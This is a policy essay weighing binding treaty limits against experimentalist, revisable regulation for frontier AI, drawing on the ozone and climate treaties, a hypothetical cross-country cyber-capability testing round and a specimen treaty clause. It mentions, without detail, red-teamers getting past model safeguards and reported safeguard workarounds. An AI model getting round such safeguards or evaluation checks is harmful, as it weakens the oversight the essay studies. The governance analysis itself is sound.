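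The California case partly supports each side. Nobody had decided in advance which carmakers would gain or lose, and the industry's interests changed as electric cars became practical, which supports Sabel and Victor. But Sabel himself says the method depends on a credible threat, and the board could make one only because it already had the legal power to impose standards that carmakers disliked. Somebody had to win that power first, as Green would insist.

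California is also a favourable case for their reply, because carmakers can stay in the same business by switching to electric cars, whereas oil companies can't convert their reserves so easily. AI developers are probably closer to carmakers, since they can use the same chips and engineers to build a safer model. They might still resist if investors had paid for the most capable model and regulators wanted a less capable one. If Green is right about the order, comparing trials in AI should wait until some regulator has the power that California's board had.

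### An argument about the EU's AI law

Crum makes the most direct case for applying experimentalism to AI. He doubts that the EU's AI Act will spread abroad as the EU's data-protection law did. That law dealt with familiar concerns such as privacy, and it spread largely because a few large platforms could not easily run a separate service for Europe. AI poses harms that nobody can yet specify, and companies can sell different versions of an AI application in different countries.

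The AI Act is also hard to copy because it leaves many of the standards for regulators, developers and outside experts to write later. It contains two approaches, a mostly national one for risky uses such as hiring and one run from Brussels for general-purpose models. Crum suggests that one may eventually prevail. He therefore expects other countries to borrow the parts that suit them and the EU to learn from their experience.

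Crum thinks AI developers need governments to vouch for their systems because customers can't check the systems themselves. Unusually, he does not see companies mainly as opponents of regulation. If he is right, a developer has a commercial reason to take part in the cycle, much as the steelmaker did.

When he published his paper in August 2025, officials were still developing many of the instruments that would put the Act into effect, and he said it was too early to test its influence empirically. He also compares experimentalism only with the export of EU rules, so a reader could accept his argument and still think that states should sign a treaty first.

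Even as a forecast, the argument is incomplete, because a law that leaves its standards open makes learning possible, but somebody still has to compare the results and change the rules. Countries could just as easily watch one another and learn nothing. Crum cites a joint statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a sign that countries share broad goals, but he also reports that the US and the UK refused to sign it.

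### One round of cyber testing

Suppose Britain, Singapore and the EU are all worried about AI models that can break into hospital networks. They agree that developers should test for this ability before release, but they haven't agreed on what result would be too dangerous. A developer wants to sell a new model in all three places, and each government tries a different kind of test.

| Where | Who tests | What they try | First result |
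|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Government staff | 50 attacks on a copy of a hospital network, up to ten hours each, with the developer's safeguards off | 12 break-ins |
| Singapore | Hired hackers | Two weeks of trying to get past the safeguards | Past them on day three |
| EU | The developer, while officials rerun a sample | 50 attacks on the same copy, up to one hour each, with safeguards off | 1 break-in |

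A panel of testers from each government and security staff from several hospitals then reviews all three trials. The developer cites the European result as evidence that its model is fairly harmless. But the British logs show that ten of the 12 break-ins came after the first hour, when the European test would already have stopped. The panel also concludes from Singapore's trial that a determined attacker will soon be using the model without its safeguards, so the results with the safeguards off are the more worrying ones.

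The three governments first revise their methods by adopting a common test that allows ten hours for each attack and includes an attempt to get past the safeguards. They then revise the goal. In nine of the 12 break-ins, the model used a flaw that the hospital could have patched months earlier. The original goal covered only what developers release, so the governments extend it to how quickly hospitals patch their software. In the next round, each country tries a different way to speed up patching.

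The default has been in place from the start. If the three governments had not agreed on a common test within a year, developers would have had to wait twelve months after training a new frontier model before releasing it in these markets. The same wait applies to any developer that withholds its logs. Nobody thinks this is a good rule, because it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones and keep useful tools from the hospitals' own security staff. But developers don't want to lose a year, and governments don't want to have to explain the delay to their hospitals, so both have a reason to cooperate.

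After several rounds, the three governments might write the common test into law, close their markets to models that failed it, and invite other countries to join. They would propose a treaty only after that. It could contain the 2029 limit on models that break into well-defended networks, but by then the negotiators would know which network to test models on, how long to let a model try, and what success rate to prohibit.

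### One model everywhere

The three governments varied their tests but all tested the same model. In Irish dairy farming, a bad plan for one field mostly pollutes the water nearby. But if Singapore approved the model and the developer then published it for anyone to download, people in London could be running it that evening, whatever British testers had found.

Regulators can therefore safely try different tests and different rules for how hospitals use a model. Trying different rules for releasing a model is much riskier, because the most permissive country may in effect decide for everyone. Both of the AI Act's approaches may be needed, although Crum treats them as possible competitors. National regulators can compare ways of using AI in hiring, for instance, while a body with wider authority has to decide whether a dangerous model can be released.

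### Too few companies to break ranks

Sabel's account of California depends on rivalry between carmakers, who talk because they fear that others will talk first. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of talking in any round, regardless of what the others do. With 20 companies, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With four companies, it is only about 34%. Crum expects many suppliers of AI applications, but only a few companies can build the most capable models on which those applications run.

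Even one company breaking with its industry can be enough, as when the chemical firm DuPont demanded a phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. But DuPont made most of its money from other products and stood to profit from the substitutes. A company that sells little except frontier models would give up more by making a similar demand.

The threat of losing a market may also be weaker for AI companies. In the 2023 interview, Barbera suggested that penalty defaults work only if companies can't easily sell elsewhere. Sabel replied that palm-oil producers shut out of Europe and North America can turn to rural China or India, but that these are poor markets with low margins. China joined the ozone treaty largely because it wanted to export refrigerators to rich countries. An American AI developer shut out of Singapore would still have its home market, which is one of the richest.

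The concentration of developers in the US raises a problem for governments too. Sabel and Zeitlin say experimentalism needs two conditions: policymakers must know that they don't know how to reach their goals, and no single actor can be able to impose a solution without considering the others. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful if Washington can decide what most of the leading developers may release. Other countries could still compare their tests, but Washington would change its rules in response only if those countries had something it wanted.

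### Results that nobody can publish

Reviewers also have to be able to see the results, but a detailed log of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions for the next one. Developers will also want to protect their trade secrets, and an intelligence agency that learned of a previously unknown flaw might prefer to keep it secret for its own use.

Governments can share information about dangerous technology, and Dorf and Sabel's examples include the regulation of nuclear power plants. The three governments could give a small group of reviewers security clearance and let them compare the logs in private. But this secrecy would remove the outside pressure that Sabel and Zeitlin rely on. In their account, governments have to justify their rules in public, so that critics at home can ask why a neighbouring country does better, and experts challenge one another publicly too.

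A private panel could still have noticed that the European attacks stopped after an hour. But a hospital in a fourth country would learn only that the model had failed a test, not which of the hospital's flaws to repair.

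## The case for combining early commitments with revisable rules

The three governments in the cyber example wrote their common test only after comparing trials, but a rule was in place from the start that imposed a twelve-month wait if they failed to agree. States can often bind themselves early in this way by committing to a procedure or a provisional number and settling the rest later, much as a three-year lease can fix the first year's rent and a method for setting the rent after that. To that extent, they do not have to choose between binding first and learning first.

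Something still has to apply while the learning goes on, and four designs differ mainly in what that is.

| Design | What states agree on first | What applies if they agree on nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with technical annexes | General duties, first numbers and a way to change them | The first numbers |
| If-then commitments | A trigger and the duties that follow | Nothing, until a model crosses the trigger |
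| Default prohibition | A date, and a committee that can approve a safer rule | A ban from that date |
| Building capacity | Reporting, testing and expert staff | No limit |

### Numbers at the back of the treaty

Ratification, the step at which a state formally accepts a treaty, is slow. In the United States it requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If a ceiling on training compute is in a treaty's main text, changing it can require approval from every legislature again. Drafters can avoid this by putting duties, institutions and voting rules in the main text and the numbers in a technical annex. The parties can then change the numbers by vote, and the changes take effect some months later without another ratification, as under the ozone treaty's adjustment rule.

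Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention with a wide scope that also contains specific obligations where states already agree. For frontier AI, that might mean a general duty to prevent catastrophes, an immediate duty to test models before release, and an annex that starts nearly empty.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal aimed at artificial superintelligence, puts its thresholds in the main text only to make the draft feel concrete. The annotations suggest that a real treaty would probably leave them out, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But moving a compute ceiling to an annex would delegate more than inspection details, which only determine how to check compliance. The ceiling defines what the treaty prohibits, so whoever controls the annex would control most of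 what the treaty does.

The voting rule therefore matters. Suppose a treaty has 40 parties and requires 21 votes to lower the ceiling and 30 to raise it. The drafters must still decide whether a party that loses a vote can opt out. If it can, the country with the most chips may ignore a lower ceiling. Otherwise, that country's legislature has to accept ceilings nobody has proposed yet, and it may refuse to join. One compromise is for the main text to set a range, say from 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, and let the parties move the ceiling within it by vote. Legislatures would then know the lowest and highest ceilings they might have to accept.

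Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example of a threshold that shouldn't be fixed in statute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out other work on the model, so the two amounts aren't strictly comparable. Still, the threshold would have looked out of date almost at once, and changing it would have taken a new bill.

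Drafters also have to guess which parts will need changing. The EU's AI Act leaves it largely to a regulator to define which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but the Act itself specifies that these rules apply to models, not companies. As Winter and Bullock point out, it is now often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow. The regulator can't solve that by adjusting a threshold.

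### Duties that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Companies used the idea before diplomats did. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a developer can set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists similar conditions for halting release and development, along with plans to update the policies over time. A company that writes its own policy can move a trigger as its models approach it, whereas under a treaty it would need other people's consent.

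A treaty version needs a trigger, a test, a duty and a condition for ending that duty. For example, if a model breaks into an agreed copy of a hospital network in more than five of 50 ten-hour attempts, its developer must inform the other parties, withhold the model and protect it against theft until a retest finds five or fewer successful attempts. In the earlier example, the British trial would have triggered these duties, but the European one would not have, because it had a one-hour limit. The parties therefore have to agree on the test as well as the threshold, and even an agreed test may be unreliable.

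Governments that disagree about the danger can still agree early on duties that apply only if a model crosses a set trigger. Suppose the duties would cost a country $10 billion. A government that puts the chance of a trigger at 2% has an expected cost of $200 million, which it may accept to keep good relations with a government that puts the chance at 60%. Both can then sign, for different reasons. But if a model does cross the trigger, the sceptical government faces the full $10 billion and has a strong incentive to dispute the test.

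The trigger can also be a judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, as summarised in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, proposes that states call a pause once AI safety institutes judge the dangers, such as people losing control of AI, too great to accept. A judgement can cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, but it gives officials a lot of discretion. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) argues that triggers should be as clear-cut as possible, so that a government can't shut down a model because it dislikes the company. It points to a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Harm can be measured against those thresholds only after a disaster, so deciding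 before release whether a model would contribute to one still requires discretion.

A waiting period avoids some of this. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The wait would apply without anyone first having to show that the model was dangerous, though someone would have to define "powerful".

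### Banned unless a committee acts

Under a default prohibition, an activity becomes unlawful on a set date unless a committee for that area has approved a safer rule. It is a penalty default written into a treaty. A clause on cyber security might read:

> **Article 9. Models capable of cyber attack**
>
> 1. From 1 January 2029, each party shall prohibit the release of new frontier AI models in its territory, except under a safety rule that the Cyber Committee has approved and published.
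> 2. The parties shall elect the Committee's 15 members for three-year terms. At least five shall be independent security experts.
> 3. The Committee needs ten votes to approve, loosen or renew a rule, and eight to tighten one. A rule lapses after two years unless the Committee renews it.
> 4. The parties may change the date in paragraph 1 only by amending this treaty.

Suppose that by the summer of 2028, eight committee members support a rule allowing the release of any model with no more than one break-in in 50 attempts. Five want to require no break-ins in 200 attempts. The other two oppose the release of any new models. No proposal gets ten votes, and on 1 January 2029 the prohibition takes effect. People can keep using older models, and companies can still train new ones, but nobody can release them in any party's territory.

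The deadlock now hurts the eight most, since they wanted releases to go ahead. They need two more votes, so they will probably offer a stricter test, such as no break-ins in 100 attempts. If two of the five accept, the rule passes and releases resume. Without the default, companies would have kept releasing models throughout the deadlock, and the five would have had to make concessions.

But the clause puts no pressure on members who like the prohibition, and six of the 15 are enough to keep it in place. Those six might come from countries with no AI developers, which would lose little by the delay, or from countries whose companies are behind. The drafters could let the required majority fall to eight after a year of deadlock, but that would shift the advantage of stalling to members who want the lenient rule, since eight of them could wait out the year and pass it on their own.

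In June 2026 the US came close to a default prohibition, with no committee that could lift it. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, and the company shut them down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from the same month, argues that a nominally voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements not even the administration knew. On that view, the answer to any company with a model as capable as Mythos would be "no" until somebody wrote a standard.

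*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after informal negotiations. The pressure did lead to talks, but the next company can't tell from an informal deal what it will have to do. The specimen clause therefore allows releases only under a published rule.

### Preparing without choosing

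Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They think AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, though nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also think AI's military uses mean it will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. Governments should therefore start building them before they know which rules they will want.

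The first steps are to require developers to report on their models, have auditors check the reports, and protect employees who warn the government about a danger. Winter and Bullock say that one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Governments would also test models themselves and hire people with the skills to do so. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

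The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that the stakes justify funding even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They are far more careful about harming innovation.

Some of this preparation can be international. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, a regime based on verification, or an international monopoly was the most feasible way to govern AI, but that some policies would be useful under all three. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. Neither country would have to accept a limit first, but if they later wanted one, they would already have some way to check compliance.

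In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future, and that even people who wanted one should support their measures in the meantime. The November elections have since changed Congress. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes. Wiblin sees some signs of veto-proof majorities for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, so measures of the kind Winter and Bullock favour still look the easiest to pass.

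People who want early limits can reasonably object that waiting also closes off options, because once a company has trained a dangerous model, it is too late for governments to prevent its training. Winter and Bullock reply that limits in democracies might not reduce the overall risk, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their point about authoritarian states is an argument against acting alone, but it would support an international limit if states could agree on an enforceable one.

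Libertarians worry about the opposite, that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock compares this to giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies won't start "hallucinating nails." He admits he can't rule out abuse, but he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public ever demands regulation in a hurry.

### Lobbyists at every review

If governments can revise a numerical limit, companies can lobby them to relax it. The companies that would gain from a looser limit are few and rich, while the people who would bear the risk are scattered and mostly not paying attention. If each annual review had a 10% chance of an unjustified relaxation, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 65%.

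The specimen clause has two protections against this. It takes more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it, and a rule that the committee fails to renew lapses into a ban, so companies can't win by delaying. An experimentalist would object that the same protections make a bad first guess hard to correct. If the first test wrongly fails harmless models, six cautious members can keep it in place until it lapses, and then keep the ban in place. The drafters could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on evidence that would require the committee to reconsider a rule, but they can't make rules hard to relax for bad reasons without also making them harder to relax for good ones.

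Fixing a number doesn't prevent lobbying either. Earlier versions of SB 1047 left the definition of a covered model to a regulator who could update it. Winter and Bullock think the $100 million threshold was probably added to reassure start-ups and others that the bill would affect only very large businesses, so outside interests seem to have shaped the number before legislators voted on it.

Rasser makes a similar reply to people who fear that industry would capture a permanent review agency. The June shutdown began after Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around the Anthropic models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Rasser argues that when one company's unchecked claim can determine what the government does, the government is already captured. This is a strong argument against improvising, but it doesn't show that an agency would resist the same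 pressure. Rasser wants the law creating the agency to include safeguards against capture.

### The agreement that is missing

A more basic problem is that the default prohibition would require a treaty, and a government that refuses to sign a limit today has no obvious reason to sign a clause that could ban every new model in 2029. It might sign because it expects the committee to approve a rule in time. But it may well leave the treaty if the committee fails to do so, and if everyone expects it to leave, the threat of a ban won't put much pressure on the committee.

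*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the US and China. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If both claims are right, the two countries have a reason to sign an agreement and a way to check each other's compliance. But as the payoff table showed, a government that thinks the danger is small will still push ahead with development unless it expects a penalty.

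A country could also start with domestic rules. The AI 2040 team put international coordination before serious domestic regulation in its plan, but has since become less sure of that order. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to begin with American rules and expand them later. They expect slower American progress to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to train their own on. Lawfare's "Chips for Peace" proposal is partly international from the start, because the US and its allies would promise one another to regulate frontier AI at home.

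Countries without leading developers can also use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the EU to open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. These countries could adopt Article 9 among themselves even if neither the United States nor China signed it. A developer that wanted to sell new models to their hospitals and banks would then have a reason to help the committee agree on a rule. But the ban would give them no leverage over a model that its developer kept in-house and used to build the next one.

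## What the ozone and climate treaties show

Advocates of early limits and experimentalists both cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence for their approach, and both can find support in its text. Governments agreed on a legally binding numerical limit with a deadline before they knew how industry would meet it. They also agreed on a procedure for replacing the limit, and replaced it twice within five years.

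The two main climate treaties each kept only part of that design. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets that were very slow to change. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and is expected to choose a stricter one every few years.

### From spray cans to a 50% cut

In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might be destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Rowland and Molina estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, make foam for mattresses, clean electronics and push deodorant out of spray cans.

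Governments first restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, according to a study of the Montreal Protocol's costs that the Pacific Northwest Laboratory did for the US energy department. Several other countries also banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in the late 1970s, when damage to the ozone layer was still only a theory. World use of CFCs kept growing anyway, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) history of the treaty, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012).

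In March 1985, 43 countries met in Vienna, hoping to draft binding limits. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Economic Community would accept only a 30% cut, according to *Ozone diplomacy* (2019). According to the diplomatic history archive ADST, the resulting treaty, the Vienna Convention, was a framework for joint research and contained very little about emissions. That same year, scientists obtained the first real proof that ozone was thinning over Antarctica, but had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible.

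CFC manufacturers had opposed any limits without proof that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and an industry alliance agreed to support global limits. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The table gives the protocol's original limits for industrialised countries, and the two revisions that followed, as a share of each country's 1986 consumption.

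| Agreed in | CFCs | Halons (for fire extinguishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

The ozone treaty set its first numerical limits before it had sector committees, but it already required the parties to consult experts. The original text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), required the parties to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The parties set up the first panels in 1989. By 2005 the technical panel had six committees, for chemicals, foams, halons, medical uses, crop fumigants and refrigeration.

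Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. Even so, two years after the signing, fewer than 10 of more than 140 developing countries had ratified the treaty. In 1990 the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run the fund. It had about $240 million for its first three years, and UNEP put its average over 22 years at about $120 million a year. Part of the money pays for at least one full-time ozone official in even the smallest member countries.

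The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, though a non-member could escape the ban by proving that it met the treaty's limits. From 1993, members also had to count any CFCs they sold to non-members as their own consumption, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 to a non-member had to report 100 tonnes rather than 70. By 2012 every country had joined, and no member had ever had to enforce the sanctions.

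By then, members had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%. UNEP expected the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 state between 2050 and 2075 if everyone kept to the rules.

### Changing the number without a new treaty

The parties moved the end of CFC production from "not planned" to 2000 and then to 1996 without asking any legislature to ratify the new dates. Article 2(9) of the treaty makes this possible:

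1. The expert panels report, and a member proposes a new limit.
2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, the 1987 text allowed two-thirds of those voting to decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption.
4. The decision binds every member, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

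A legislature that ratified the treaty had already accepted this procedure, so it did not have to approve each change it produced. The parties adopted the London limits on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Some changes are tiny. In 1995 the parties tightened a limit on HCFCs, which many companies used as a temporary replacement for CFCs, by changing "Three point one" to "Two point eight", according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

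The drafters made it harder to cancel the 50% cut than to deepen it. Cancelling it required two-thirds of the votes, from members with at least two-thirds of total consumption, whereas a deeper cut needed members with only half. A group with 40% of consumption could therefore block cancellation, but its share of consumption alone was not enough to block a deeper cut. The specimen clause on cyber attacks has the same protection against lobbying.

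The consumption test gave the biggest users of CFCs a lot of power, and in 1990 the parties replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. As of 2012, they had reached every decision by consensus and had never needed to vote. It is hard to know how much the voting rule mattered, but a country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise before anyone calls one.

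Article 2(9) covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add a chemical or create the Multilateral Fund, the parties had to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The list grew from eight chemicals in 1987 to nearly 100 by 2012, so amendments were a substantial part of the work. Members could respond quickly when they learned that a listed chemical was more dangerous than they had thought, but they took longer to respond to one that wasn't listed.

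### Who can claim Montreal

The ozone treaty appeals to advocates of early limits because states agreed on a number and a date while companies were still looking for substitutes, and the companies then found them. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty caused that search by comparing molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles rose by 500%. In the version published in 2025, Dugoua argues that this contradicts the common story that substitutes were already available.

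This is much better evidence that a binding date speeds up research than anything advocates of AI treaties have offered so far. Although the comparison group controls for general trends in chemistry, it doesn't control for the alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole, which would have drawn researchers to CFC substitutes even without a treaty. The increase also followed a series of agreements, so it can't be used to measure how much the 50% cut achieved before the parties replaced it with a stricter target.

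Sabel and Victor read the same history differently. In their view, the numerical target only started the search for solutions, and the sector committees made that search succeed by comparing what companies had tried and telling the parties what was feasible. Halons fit this account well. In 1987 governments thought halons so essential for fighting fires that they could agree only to freeze consumption. In 1992 they agreed to end consumption in industrialised countries by 1994. UNEP concludes that governments had underestimated both the cuts that the ozone layer needed and industry's ability to make them.

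In Sabel and Victor's own best example, a binding global commitment came two years before the panels, which is awkward for their argument. They can fairly call the commitment a provisional first step, but a country that failed to meet it would still have broken international law.

The ozone history also offers little support for making the first limit strict and permanent. UNEP's projections indicate that the 1987 cuts alone would not have protected the ozone layer. The 50% limit, due in July 1998, never applied to the industrialised countries because their limit had already been zero for two and a half years. Starting with a weak limit was tolerable because ozone damage builds up gradually, so a limit that is too weak for three years does only three years' extra harm. Advocates of early AI limits who fear one irreversible failure can't assume that the harm from a weak first limit would be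 similarly gradual.

Some experience with cutting CFCs also came before the target. Americans had lived without most CFC aerosols for nine years when the treaty was signed, so negotiators knew that at least this part of the cut was possible. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory expected that some other countries could meet the early cuts just by restricting aerosols, an option the United States had already used.

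The order was therefore national bans on an easily replaced use, a weak but binding international target, sector-by-sector research, and finally strict binding targets. This fits neither "targets first" nor "experimentation first", but it supports making the first international commitment early, as long as it is modest enough for countries to accept and easy to tighten.

### Twenty years of asthma inhalers

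The most common asthma inhaler uses a gas to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. For decades that gas was a CFC. When industrialised countries stopped producing CFCs in January 1996, no replacement inhaler was ready for the hundreds of millions of people who needed one, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016). The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) reports that manufacturers then used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make around 500 million inhalers, which works out to about 20 grams each.

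When the parties met in Copenhagen and moved the ban forward to 1996, they also prepared for cases like this. They agreed to count a use as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. The applicant also had to keep emissions low and use up existing stocks first.

UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) describes the exemption process. A manufacturer applied to its government, which could refuse. If the government agreed, it sent a nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 31 January. The medical committee checked whether the inhaler met the criteria, the technical panel reported by 30 April, and the parties decided at their annual meeting. An exemption covered a specific quantity for a specific period. The company had to show that it still needed CFCs, and the ban applied unless the parties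 granted an exemption.

The exemptions shrank as alternatives appeared. In 2000 the parties agreed that any new CFC inhaler approved after that year would qualify only if it was shown to be essential in its own right. In 2003 they agreed to refuse CFCs, from the end of 2005, to any industrialised country without a dated plan for giving up CFC inhalers that contained only salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

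National regulators then decided when patients could safely switch. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the US, proposed to decide mostly drug by drug, so that a new salbutamol inhaler would not end the exemption for a different medicine. US law did not allow CFC use to continue once acceptable alternatives existed.

The last CFC inhalers were due to be phased out in 2016, twenty years after the general ban. UNEP's *2018 Report of the Medical and Chemical Technical Options Committee* (2018) concludes that the transition did no significant harm to human health. The committee helped run the transition, so it was partly assessing its own work, but widespread untreated asthma would have been difficult to hide.

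The switch created another problem, because most manufacturers moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. By 2018 companies were making about 800 million HFC inhalers a year, with a climate effect equal to about 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The parties had added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, through the slower process of amendment.

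This is very close to the default prohibition in the specimen clause. The deadline applied to almost everyone, and doctors and manufacturers still had time to learn. But the parties could be generous with exemptions because the harm grew in proportion to the amount exempted. An extra tonne of CFCs for inhalers did about as much harm as any other tonne, and the parties could calculate that harm before agreeing. They could not do the same for an exemption covering a single AI model that can break into power stations.

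### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol set a negotiated limit on greenhouse gases for each industrialised country for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada gave notice of its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were well above its target. The treaty contained no trade restrictions against countries that stayed out or left.

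The treaty was also slow to take effect. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, it did not meet these conditions until Russia ratified, and it entered into force in 2005, according to the consultancy Circular Ecology. In December 2012 the parties adopted an amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. The London limits on CFCs had taken just over eight months to enter into force.

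Emissions trends alone don't show whether the Kyoto Protocol worked. Critics often point out that global emissions kept rising after Kyoto, but much of the growth came from countries without targets, and emissions might have risen faster without the treaty. Circular Ecology calculates that carbon dioxide emissions from the original Kyoto parties fell by 12.5% between 1990 and 2012, well beyond their target of 4.7%. Supporters can't credit the treaty with all of that fall, because some of it came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which began before countries had negotiated any targets.

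Economists therefore try to estimate what a country would have emitted without the treaty. In the synthetic control method, they construct a weighted average of places that had no target, choosing the weights so that its emissions closely match the country's before the treaty. Suppose both are at 100 in the starting year. If the average then rises to 110 while the country rises only to 102, economists would estimate that the treaty made the country's emissions about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, even though they rose.

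*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) found an effect of about that size. It used a generalised version of this method to compare industrialised countries' emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the treaty. Kyoto reduced emissions in the countries that ratified it by about 7%, according to *Yes, it was a success*, Climate Foresight's interview with Maamoun.

Almer and Winkler (2015) had reached a less favourable result in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. They also used synthetic controls, with data on countries and US states, and found no significant effect on carbon dioxide emissions for any of the major emitters with binding targets. In the published version, they wrote slightly more cautiously of "very little evidence" of a reduction.

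The two findings could both be true. An effect of 7% across many countries can be too small to distinguish from error in any one of them, and smaller emitters may have done more than large ones. Almer and Winkler also warn that problems with this kind of country-level comparison can invalidate results from older methods. This evidence suggests that Kyoto had a modest effect at best, but it doesn't establish that Kyoto had none.

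Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to make it stricter over time. A country can miss its pledge without breaking a binding target. Developing countries, which had no emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, also make pledges.

The effect of the Paris Agreement on emissions is harder to estimate in the same way, because almost every country joined within a few years, leaving few to compare against. Researchers can instead compare emissions with an old forecast, but then they have to decide how much of the difference is due to Paris and how much to cheaper solar panels. Countries meeting their pledges is also weak evidence of its effect, because a country that already expected to cut emissions by 10% could pledge that amount and meet the pledge without changing anything.

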